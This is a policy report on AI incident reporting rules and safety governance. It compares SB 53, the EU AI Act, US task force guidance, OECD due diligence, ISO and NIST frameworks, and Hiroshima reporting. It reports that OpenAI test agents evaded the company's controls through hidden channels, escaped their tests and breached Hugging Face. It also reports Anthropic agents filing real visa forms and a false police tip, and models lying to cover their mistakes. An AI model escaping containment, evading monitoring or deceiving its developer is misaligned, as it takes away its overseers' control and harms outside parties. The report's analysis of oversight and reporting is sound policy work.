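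SB 53's reporting trigger for models that deceive their developer does not require harm. The agents used hidden channels to get around OpenAI's controls, so the trigger at least arguably applies. The exception for tests that provoke deception may not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not evasion of its own controls. Whether the incident was reportable then depends on whether the breach showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for the world, which suggests that it saw the risk as higher than it had previously thought. California's officials evidently did not consider this sufficient evidence.

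In the EU, OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, though it is unclear whether the company had to. Fischer and Presta say the breach arguably involved none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The easiest harm to argue would be an infringement of fundamental rights, if the private data concerned identifiable people, but most of the reported attacks did not expose personal data.

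The European Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The code of practice's five-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 25 July, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face. The AI Act may not cover the main model, however, because the Act regulates models that companies put on the market and this one was for internal research only. A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

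The table applies four sets of terms to the main events. Only the Californian entry for Hugging Face reflects an official decision; the others follow from the texts.

| Event | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act | OECD terms | US agencies' terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet, May | Probably not reportable | No listed harm | AI hazard | Control incident |
| Hugging Face breach, July | Below the threshold | Disputed | AI incident | Control incident and cybersecurity incident |
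| Visa applications, May and August | Not reportable: no injury | No listed harm | AI hazard | Control incident |
| False homicide tip, July | Not reportable: no injury | Probably no listed harm | AI incident if it diverted police from other work; otherwise a hazard | Control incident |

The OECD's terms give the most natural classification of the Hugging Face case. Agents took private data and the company had to repair its systems, so there was harm, but hardly enough to call the incident serious. The visa applications are a hazard because they could have misled consular staff if someone had processed them.

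GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent external investigation of a reported incident or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The AI Office can still choose to investigate. According to Fischer and Presta, it judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an inquiry.

### Washington demands immediate disclosure

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have escaped a test. On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after the administration's term for advanced AI. Its first action, prompted by the visa applications, was to tell AI companies to report rogue behaviour and put it right immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It also demanded that companies co-operate with law enforcement and called the requirement "not optional" (Cross,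 2026, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*).

No statute backs the demand, and its legal force is doubtful. A company might still comply, because the administration has other kinds of influence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. Few companies would want to be caught hiding an incident while waiting for that approval.

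The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

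The next day the federal agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. Such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

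This definition avoids the main weakness of SB 53 because it depends on what the agent did, not on whether anyone got hurt. It also excludes actions that an attacker directed. If a stranger tricks an agent into filing a visa application, the agencies do not treat this as a control incident, because the stranger's instructions are the primary cause. Michael's system should also cover jailbreaks, so companies will need to distinguish them from control incidents.

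Several of the ten practices address mistakes that OpenAI described in August:

| Practice | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Monitor for unexpected activity | Its monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover these tests |
| Collect and keep evidence | Rebuilding the crashed service erased the agents' messages |
| Verify containment before resuming | Tests resumed after the rebuild, and the agents escaped again |
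| Build readiness to respond | One team's observations did not reach the people handling the July crash |

The last three practices, which cover reporting, say companies should co-ordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies also ask each company to set its own severity criteria, and leave common severity scores to future work. Until common scores exist, two companies could rate the same escape differently.

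To encourage reporting, the administration's task force urged agencies in November to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an item on the news page of the software company Emergent. Hashim and colleagues report that the task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It is unclear whether Michael's reporting system is running yet.

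Three new bills are before Congress: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. A statute could also make incident reporting compulsory, and it is unclear whether the task force can do that on its own.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

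GovAI published its brief on 18 September, before the visa applications became public. It recommends that governments:

- require reports of near misses
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events
- make it easier to trace an agent to the company behind it
- specify which data developers must preserve
- test legal protections, known as safe harbours, for early and candid reports
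- require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

The Hugging Face breach is good evidence for reporting near misses. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. A report in May could have prompted an outsider to ask whether the tests were safe to continue. But somebody at OpenAI would first have had to recognise the event as a near miss, and the people with authority over the July response did not know about it. A duty to report would therefore need to come with a duty to pass such observations up within the company.

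The obvious objection is the burden of reporting. If a developer runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and an agent probes something it should not in 1 task out of 1,000, that makes 36,500 events a year, nearly all of them harmless. The split suggested for triage errors would work here too. Developers would file individual reports only when an agent gets past a control, for example by reaching the internet from a sealed test, and would report monthly totals for the rest. They would also have to report a sudden rise in the totals. OpenAI found afterwards that unauthorised communication between agents had become more frequent over a training run that contributed to the research model, which is the kind of change monthly totals should reveal.

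The recommendation to cover training and internal use is the easiest to defend. All the incidents described above happened during training or tests, some with models the public could not use. A law that applies only once a product is on sale would miss them. Companies may fear that regulators will learn about unreleased models, but an incident report can describe what an agent did without describing how the developer built it.

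Tracing agents reliably is harder. Hugging Face did not know for at least five days whose agents had attacked it, and an identifying label might have shortened that time. The label would have to keep working when an agent uses stolen login details and other companies' servers, as these agents did. A label would be more useful in a case like the visa applications, where an agent submits an ordinary form on a public website.

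Both companies' experience strongly supports the recommendation on data. OpenAI accidentally destroyed evidence when it rebuilt its service. According to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress had to ask Anthropic twice whether anyone had observed unusual traffic in its tests before 23 July, and also asked whether anyone had collected network logs. Logs cost money to store and can contain private data and working passwords. Limiting how long companies keep them would reduce both problems. Six months, the EU's minimum for keeping logs of high-risk systems, would have been long enough to investigate the Philadelphia tip.

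### Who investigates, and who can use the findings

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face incident. The security company CrowdStrike advised on OpenAI's investigation, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated why the models had misbehaved and published their own report. OpenAI was considerably more open than any law required. But GovAI notes that these voluntary investigations were limited in scope and left important questions unanswered. A company that invites investigators can also decide what they examine, and other companies may not invite any.

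Mandatory investigations create a secrecy problem because investigators may see unpatched security flaws and details of unreleased models. But secrecy did not prevent OpenAI from publishing a full technical report on the most sensitive case so far, 36 days after disclosing its role. Governments could limit the burden by requiring outside investigations only for events above a set severity. Near misses should sometimes qualify, as they do in international aviation, where investigators must also look for causes rather than someone to blame.

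Companies have more reason to worry about liability, since a candid report may record what engineers knew and when, as Hoefer notes. The task force adds to this worry. Its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*, so a company that reports to the task force is informing the head of a consumer-protection agency that can take companies to court.

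The criminal risk may be smaller than companies fear. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US anti-hacking statute requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, and intent is hard to attribute to anyone when an agent acts by itself. Civil claims are a bigger danger. The task force can urge federal agencies to be lenient with companies that report, but this does not bind state attorneys general or victims who sue.

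A sensible safe harbour would stop regulators from fining a company on the basis of a report it filed promptly, but would let them prove the same facts from other evidence. It should not cover a company that reports late, hides part of what happened or ignores an earlier warning. The last condition would be the most contentious, because OpenAI had a warning in May and a court would have to decide whether one team's knowledge counted as the company's. Victims should keep their right to compensation in any case, because Hugging Face, unlike the company running the test, did nothing to bring on the attack.

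GovAI's last recommendation covers what happens after an incident is reported. OpenAI says that staff who receive its most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is a good rule, and a regulator or auditor should check that staff follow it, including overnight. Anthropic has also revised its evaluations, but the reporting laws don't require either company to prove that its changes work.

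Companies also have to learn from each other's incidents. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates formal reports to an authority from continuous sharing among developers, researchers and governments. The visa case suggests why both are necessary. Nineteen of the 20 applications came in August, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that agents had escaped from tests, so disclosure alone did not get every test changed in time. The failures were not identical, and OpenAI's full report appeared only on 26 August, but it was already public that a test agent might reach a live website.

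### When an incident concerns other countries

A national reporting system may still leave foreign governments uninformed. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Its procedure has three outcomes: escalate the incident for international co-ordination, issue an alert so that others can share information or offer help, or discard it as needing no international response.

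Assessors work through eight criteria in order. They first ask whether AI helped cause the event and whether the event falls within scope, since existing rules may exclude military uses, for example. They then immediately escalate three kinds of event, even without proof of harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of developer control. For other events, they look for earlier incidents with the same root cause, judge the kind and severity of harm, and ask whether the harm could spread across borders or become irreversible. The final criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere.

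The immediate triggers resemble the World Health Organization's rule for smallpox, under which a country must report even a single case. Reporting before any harm is known makes sense for stolen weights, because the developer may never see what a thief does with them. Gomez and colleagues find that the EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm occurs, and that neither has a working method for adding up small, related incidents.

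The group tried its criteria on ten cases. Five qualified for escalation, two for an alert and three for no response. The criteria worked better on sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, than on harm that builds up slowly. They also ruled out an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the group had classed as a near miss. Testing ten cases chosen by the framework's designers can reveal weaknesses, but not how many false alarms the framework would produce in daily use.

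The Hugging Face breach appears to meet the loss-of-control criterion, because OpenAI's agents acted outside its control for days. It could still lead only to an alert, as one of the ten cases did even though it also involved loss of control. The visa applications would probably deserve an alert at most. But if they and the false police tip came from the same weakness in Anthropic's tests, assessors could judge them together as a series instead of considering only the 20 harmless forms.

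Escalation also carries risks. A government that shares an incident early may reveal a security flaw to rivals or embarrass a domestic company, and the US task force is chaired by the director of national intelligence, whose agencies have a reputation for guarding information. Countries could start with a smaller step, a list of emergency contacts available around the clock to companies as well as governments. This would not require agreement on the eight criteria. The Australian breach crossed a border and involved a government system, yet OpenAI's notice went to a public inbox. With such a list, the notice would at least have reached someone who could act on it.

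## How organisations carry out the commitment

The OECD addresses its AI Principles to companies as well as governments, so a company can act on Principle 1.4 before any law requires it to. The company can choose from several voluntary instruments, which differ mainly in who writes them and whether an outsider checks the result.

| Instrument | Author | Main purpose | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
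| Due diligence guidance | OECD | Dealing with harm along the whole supply chain | None routinely; complaints can go to a government contact point |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, a US federal agency | Organising a company's work on AI risk | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies | Setting up a management system for AI | A certification auditor, if the company hires one |
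| Frontier safety framework | The company itself | Limiting severe risks from its most capable models | Varies; California makes large developers publish and follow one |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | OECD, at the G7's request | Publishing answers about risk practices | Eligibility and completeness only |

### The OECD's six steps

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) sets out a procedure for applying the principles. Due diligence here means looking for harm that a business might cause or be involved in, and then dealing with it. The guidance is meant for suppliers of inputs such as data, computing power and money, companies that build or operate AI systems, and companies that use them. For the hospital's triage tool, these could be the firm that labelled the training data, the vendor and the hospital.

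| Step | What a company should do | What the triage vendor might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed | Adopt policies, set risk tolerances, make senior managers responsible | Set a maximum rate of missed emergencies and name the person who can withdraw the tool |
| 2. Identify and assess | Look broadly for risks, then study the worst in depth | Find out which hospitals use monitors it has never tested |
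| 3. Cease, prevent and mitigate | Stop causing harm and reduce the remaining risks | Block rankings based on untested monitors |
| 4. Track | Check whether the measures work | Compare missed emergencies before and after the block |
| 5. Communicate | Explain how it deals with harm | Tell every hospital which monitors it has tested |
| 6. Remediate | Provide a remedy or help others provide one | Help compensate an injured patient |

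How much a company has to do about a harm depends on how it is involved. If it causes the harm, it should stop and repair the damage. If it contributes, it should end its contribution, repair its share and press the others involved to act. If it is only linked to the harm through a business partner, it should use its influence on that partner. A vendor that sells the triage tool to a hospital, knowing that the hospital's monitors are untested, probably contributes to any resulting injury. If its data supplier mistreats the people who label patient records, the vendor is only linked to that harm, but it could become a contributor if it buys the data for years without objecting.

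A company that cannot tackle every risk at once should start with the most severe and likely ones. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. If an AI system rarely misses heart attacks but often delays patients with broken wrists, the OECD expects the company to show that it is watching both risks and to explain its priorities, but gives no formula for weighing them.

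Most of the advice on robustness, security and safety comes under Step 3. It includes red teaming, protecting model weights, watching for malicious insiders, monitoring changes in performance and having a way to deactivate a failing system quickly. But red teaming applies only "where commensurate with the risk", and the OECD calls due diligence "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement". This flexibility is fair to a start-up with six employees, but it also means that almost any company can say it is complying.

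The guidance adds a way to complain, which the AI Recommendation lacks. It also implements the OECD's older guidelines for multinational enterprises, under which governments run National Contact Points that hear complaints about companies. These offices can mediate and publish their conclusions but can't impose fines. *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, by Australia's contact point (AusNCP), calls the guidance the most comprehensive available on AI risk management. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, by the campaign group OECD Watch, objects that the guidance does not set out the wide range of harms AI can do to people and the environment, but still recommends citing it in complaints.

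### NIST's four functions and the ISO certificate

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: set policies and responsibilities, and make it safe for staff to raise concerns
- Map: establish what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could hurt
- Measure: test for those risks and track them
- Manage: decide which risks to treat, and treat them

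The triage vendor might map the danger of unfamiliar monitors, measure how many emergencies the tool misses with each, and manage the risk by blocking the worst monitors. If nobody at the company has the authority to order the block, the fault is in the Govern function.

The OECD's guidance includes tables that match its steps to other frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Step 1 corresponds to NIST's Govern function, Step 2 mostly to Map, Step 3 mostly to Manage and Step 4 to Measure. A company that already uses NIST's framework has therefore done much of what the OECD asks, though perhaps not the work on remedies and consulting affected people, which the OECD thinks other frameworks treat less fully. NIST sets no pass mark and issues no certificate, so two companies can truthfully say they use its framework after doing very different amounts of work.

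Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. To qualify, a company has to set up a management system, with leaders who take responsibility, a method for assessing and treating risks, internal reviews and a way to correct problems. An annex lists controls on matters such as data quality, event logs and communication about incidents. The company can then hire a certification body, whose auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

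The certificate is evidence that the company had such a system at the time of the audit and broadly followed it, but not that a product is safe. If the vendor decides that its tool may miss 10 percent of emergencies, records its reasons, tests the tool every month and stays within the limit, it could well earn a certificate, since the standard sets no maximum for missed emergencies. A competitor with a 2 percent limit might fail because its records are untidy.

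A certificate may also cover only one office or product. The hospital should ask what the certificate covers and request the "statement of applicability", in which the company lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out the others.

### Frontier developers' own frameworks

Developers of the most capable models have written safety frameworks for risks such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. A framework typically sets capability thresholds, describes the tests that show whether a model has reached one, and lists the safeguards that must then be in place. Under the version of its policy in force in autumn 2025, Anthropic had to run a full round of tests after a fourfold increase in effective computation (training computation adjusted for better methods) or six months of further fine-tuning.

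The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' arrangements that autumn. Some of the frameworks have changed since.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Audit or outside review in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, with oversight by the board and a trust | Security audits; outside review of procedures about once a year |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by an internal group; a board committee can reverse them | Independent security audits; outside evaluation "when warranted" |
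| Google DeepMind | Internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold | Audit appears only as an example of a safeguard |
| Meta | A leadership team of unclear membership | No audit function |
| xAI | Not clearly defined | No audit function |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No public framework found | No public framework found |

Even the more detailed frameworks leave a lot to the company's discretion. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic describes its safeguards as broad outcomes, without measurable protocols, and that Google DeepMind does not specify its security measures because it expects them to change. Google DeepMind's reason has some merit, since a fixed list of defences would soon be out of date. xAI argues in its framework that the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh a risk that a benchmark has identified, which makes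 the threshold closer to a factor in a business decision than to a limit.

The frameworks were also weak on reporting failures. Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform governments if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no company framework for reporting serious incidents. Less than a year later, Google was slow to disclose the Gemini hacks.

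The most recent independent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic came first overall and led five of the six categories. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, because of its broader evaluations and its work with outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral, the French developer, came last despite being based in the region with the strictest AI law. The grades are informed opinions about companies rather than measurements of their products, because the institute's reviewers reward transparency and governance as well as results.

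### Who reports under the Hiroshima process

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. It then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code. The resulting reporting framework opened in February 2025. Organisations answer a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

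Version 1 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions, most of them open-ended, in seven sections: risk identification, risk management and security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling of AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. The first question was how an organisation classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". Companies could use their answers to define "unreasonable", which Principle 1.4 does not define. Other questions covered how they tested systems before moving them beyond development, and whether they used incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to identify risks.

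The answers were hard to compare. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Comparing two reports could therefore mean comparing a policy for every product with the tests of a single one.

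The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text. According to the OECD (2026), the new version also separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. It also includes questions about AI agents. Organisations can link their answers to the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

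The OECD lists 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026 up to 19 November.

| Country | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

France's jump from none to ten is probably partly due to its G7 presidency in 2026, since the launch took place in Paris. The participants range from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea.

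These organisations chose to report, and those that did not include all three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's index (DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral). DeepSeek was ineligible because it is based in China, but xAI and Mistral could have reported. Meta has not reported either. More than 50 organisations, including Mistral and Amazon, promised in May to use version 2.0, but fewer than half had done so by late November. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not filed again, although the framework calls for annual reports.

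### What the OECD has found so far

The OECD's 2025 analysis, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, covered the first 20 reports. It found that many organisations used red teaming and AI-assisted tests, and that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. It also found incident response plans, co-operation within the industry on incidents, and more willingness to share lessons from failures. It did not give the number of incidents or failed tests.

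Two posts on the OECD's site begin the analysis of version 2.0, using the 31 reports organisations submitted between June and September 2026. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, from November, presents the reports as evidence of how organisations carry out commitments on risk management, evaluation and incident reporting. A fuller study will include reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

The second post, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, appeared on 1 December and has firmer numbers. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of these, or 77 percent, reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they include agents in risk management across the lifecycle. Only eight, or 31 percent, described assessing the whole system, including an agent's tools, its memory, the data it can reach and other software it connects to. One of the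 eight is a firm with fewer than ten employees, so being small does not always rule out such an assessment.

The most worrying finding is that only eight organisations reported assessing whole systems. An assessment of the model alone would be unlikely to catch the kind of weakness in a test environment that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face. Still, the percentages only describe what 26 organisations that volunteered chose to report. If careful companies are more likely to take part, 77 percent is too high for the industry as a whole. But the number that assess whole systems could be too low, because a company may do so without mentioning it in a questionnaire.

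### Following one promise to its end

Outside red teaming is a good commitment to trace because someone outside the company should also have evidence of it. Anthropic should be a favourable case because it has the highest grade in the index.

The OECD's guidance recommends red teaming where the risk justifies it, and the G7 code calls for both internal and independent external testing. Version 1 of the questionnaire asked each organisation how it conducts testing, with red teaming as an example. It did not ask who the testers were or what they found.

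Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers this question by referring readers to "Internal and External Risk Assessments", a section of the company's Transparency Hub. The OECD's site therefore shows that Anthropic answered but not what it said, and Anthropic can edit the hub at any time. Bogen and her co-authors found that about a third of the organisations relied heavily on outside links, and warned that these make it harder to follow changes over time.

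The 2025 version of the company's safety framework required red teaming under its stricter deployment standard and recommended independent tests by renowned experts as one way to audit security. The framework is a promise, so evidence that outsiders did test a model has to come from the outsiders. The British AI Security Institute's disclosure about Mythos 5 is convincing evidence of such testing, partly because it embarrassed everyone involved.

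This evidence does not show how much time and access the testers had, which weaknesses they found, or whether Anthropic fixed them before release. Some of this may appear in the documents that Anthropic publishes with each model, but those are also the company's account of its own product.

Red teaming can also miss a safeguard that fails in a place the testers don't check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its risk report. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous requests for roughly 50,000 contract workers. Testers who attacked only the public product would have found its filters working.

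### What unchecked answers are good for

The OECD and many participants argue that voluntary reporting spreads good practice and lets organisations compare themselves with their peers. Some of this has happened, and several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and had made engineers, lawyers and executives talk to each other. *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, a July 2026 post on the OECD's site by Paula Goldman of Salesforce, argues that conflicting national rules are a main obstacle to responsible AI and that a common framework would help companies earn trust. Salesforce would benefit from a single set of questions because it sells AI agents to businesses in many countries, but its customers would benefit too.

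The OECD has sometimes claimed more than its evidence supports. In a press release, the OECD (2025) announced that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure", based on reports that those developers had written. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that staff check whether an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD can remove an organisation whose answers turn out to be untrue, but it would have to rely on others to find this out.

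Bogen and colleagues found most answers too general to verify. Organisations often did not distinguish what they already did from what they planned, and they rarely gave error rates or test scores. The companies under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones, although they had more staff to write the answers.

A yes-or-no answer about incident reports cannot show whether an organisation will learn from them in time. In 2025, Anthropic answered "Yes" when asked whether it used incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. That may have been true, but most of its model's mistaken visa applications came after the first escapes from tests had become public.

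Version 2.0 should make it easier to count how many organisations claim a practice, but they need no more proof to tick a box than to write a paragraph. Participants strongly objected to any ranking because they thought it would punish honest companies and discourage others from joining. They may be right, but the case for reporting also rests partly on transparency being a competitive advantage, which it can hardly be if customers cannot tell which company is safer.

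Bogen and her co-authors propose that reports state which parts an outsider has audited, who did it, when, and with what findings. This would take little extra work where an audit already exists, and it would show which parts no outsider has audited. Companies can also publish specific failures. Paganini (2026) reports in *OpenAI admits its models lie to cover their own mistakes* that OpenAI has set up a voluntary framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, starting with six reports on models that lied, faked data or bypassed rules. Other developers can use such reports to test their own models for the same faults, which they can't do with a general description of a governance process, but OpenAI still chooses which failures to publish.

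A customer can demand more information from a vendor than a reader of the OECD's website can. Before buying the triage tool, the hospital could require the vendor to hand over its test records and to state in the contract who tested the tool, on which monitors, and how many emergencies it missed. If those statements later proved false, the hospital could sue.

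## Judging whether a country has met the commitment

Under Principle 2.5, governments should encourage internationally comparable indicators and gather evidence of progress in implementing the OECD AI Principles. The Recommendation does not define success under Principle 1.4, so anyone measuring it must choose what to count. Most have counted policies, because governments publish them. It is much harder to find out how often a hospital's triage tool fails and whether a regulator responds.

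### The OECD's reviews up to 2024

A 2020 stocktake for the G20 found that few national policies stressed robustness, security and safety. According to the OECD's 2024 report to its Council, a 2021 OECD report gave examples of how governments carried out the five policy recommendations, which cover matters such as research funding and skills. A 2023 OECD report added examples for the principles themselves and looked at AI laws then being prepared. It covered initiatives that governments had reported by May 2023.

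The 2024 report relies mainly on a database to which national officials can add entries twice a year. By January 2024 it held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them from adherents. Entries range from strategy documents to funding programmes. The OECD counted about 400 adherents' initiatives on data and digital infrastructure and about 290 on research, but gave no figure for Principle 1.4. By then 41 adherents had a national AI strategy, and the OECD did not list safety among the strategies' most common themes. That fits the 2020 finding, although a government might not put its safety rules in a strategy.

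The report reaches the same conclusion for all ten principles: "Evidence indicates progress by Adherents". It has no baseline and no country scores, so readers cannot tell whether governments had done more about safety than about skills, or whether Germany had done more than Peru.

The examples under Principle 1.4 are also weaker than they look. They include impact assessments in Canada and Mexico, a national data inventory that Türkiye was still preparing, and a US memorandum on access to traceable federal data. Impact assessment and traceability belong under Principle 1.5 in the current text. The only examples that clearly still fit Principle 1.4 are laws on self-driving cars in six countries.

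The OECD also sent adherents a questionnaire in December 2023. Its chart of the main risks from advanced AI is based on seven of a possible 47 responses. The text says "most Adherents" put cybersecurity threats and disinformation at the top, which could mean as few as four governments.

The answers about obstacles are more useful, because a government gains little by admitting to them. The main difficulty was turning high-level principles into practical measures, and some governments also lacked money or technical knowledge. Some governments wanted the OECD to monitor progress through benchmarks and case studies.

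### Eleven rulebooks compared

Analysts can avoid relying on governments' own accounts by reading the rules. Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco (2024), in *AI Robustness, Security and Safety*, did this for Principle 1.4 in July 2024. Their study is part of a project that compared 11 rulebooks from seven jurisdictions:

- China's regulations on generative AI, on deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media) and on recommendation algorithms
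- the US executive order on AI of 2023, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework
- one rulebook each from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, the European Union and South Korea

The project team read each text paragraph by paragraph, labelled every provision with one of 74 types of requirement, and matched each type to an OECD principle. After the principles were revised in 2024, Giardini and Fritz also matched data security and incident notification requirements to Principle 1.4. Using the revised matching, Fritz and Giardini (2024) found in *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* that safety accounts for roughly 20 percent of requirements across the jurisdictions.

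That similarity disappears at closer range. Giardini and colleagues used a heatmap to show how the requirements under Principle 1.4 diverge, and called the result a "patchwork". They then compared five requirements in detail and found that rules differ even between jurisdictions that impose the same one. Examples from the rulebooks show how large such differences can be:

| Requirement | One version | Another version |
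|---|---|---|
| System safety | EU: high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" | US blueprint: a non-binding principle that systems should be safe |
| Data security | EU: providers of high-risk systems guard against poisoned training data where appropriate | China: generative AI services protect users' inputs and usage records |
| Registration, authorisation and licensing | China: services that can sway opinion undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms | EU: providers of most high-risk systems assess themselves |
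| Prohibition | EU: a ban on listed practices | NIST framework: no bans |
| Testing | EU: providers of high-risk systems test against thresholds they set | US executive order: developers of the most powerful models report safety test results to the government |

A company that sells the triage tool in several countries could therefore have to run different tests to meet each country's "testing" requirement. Fritz and Giardini warn that some firms may leave a market rather than work out how to comply.

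Of the 74 requirements across all the principles, only three appear in all seven jurisdictions and more than a third appear in only one or two, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Policy areas per OECD Principle* (2024). The three shared requirements concern data protection, non-discrimination and disclosure of technical documentation, and none of them limits how often a system may fail.

The percentages give more weight to long or repetitive laws than to short ones. The team counted 744 uses of the 74 requirements. If each rulebook counted only once per requirement, the total could not exceed about 690, given how many requirements appear in only one or two jurisdictions. Some rulebooks must therefore have been counted several times for the same requirement. The percentages also measure emphasis, not strictness, so a law with five weak clauses, one of them on safety, would still reach 20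 percent.

The study put binding regulations, bills and voluntary guidance side by side, which its authors say they did to create a common language for AI rules. That works well for comparing wording. It works badly as a measure of implementation, because at least five of the 11 rulebooks have since changed status:

| Rulebook | What has happened since July 2024 |
|---|---|
| US executive order | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
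| Canada's AI and Data Act | It lapsed in January 2025 |
| South Korea's bill | Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024; it took effect in January 2026, with most fines deferred |
| Brazil's bill | The Senate passed it in December 2024; the lower house had not voted by the end of 2025 |
| EU AI Act | It entered into force in August 2024; the EU later postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 |

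*Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (2026) gives the date of the US repeal and identifies uneven enforcement as a persistent gap between regimes. A heatmap limited to duties in force in December 2026 would be much emptier. It would still show China's rules, but Canada's and Brazil's entries would be blank, and the EU's would cover little beyond prohibitions and general-purpose models.

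### The index that leaves out Principle 1.4

The OECD (2026) published the OECD.AI Index on 19 February as a way to track how governments implement the Recommendation. It combines 28 indicators into a composite score for OECD member countries. The OECD's technical paper builds the index around five areas, which the OECD lists as:

- investing in AI research and development
- fostering an inclusive AI ecosystem
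- shaping governance and the policy environment
- building human capacity and preparing for changes in the labour market
- international co-operation

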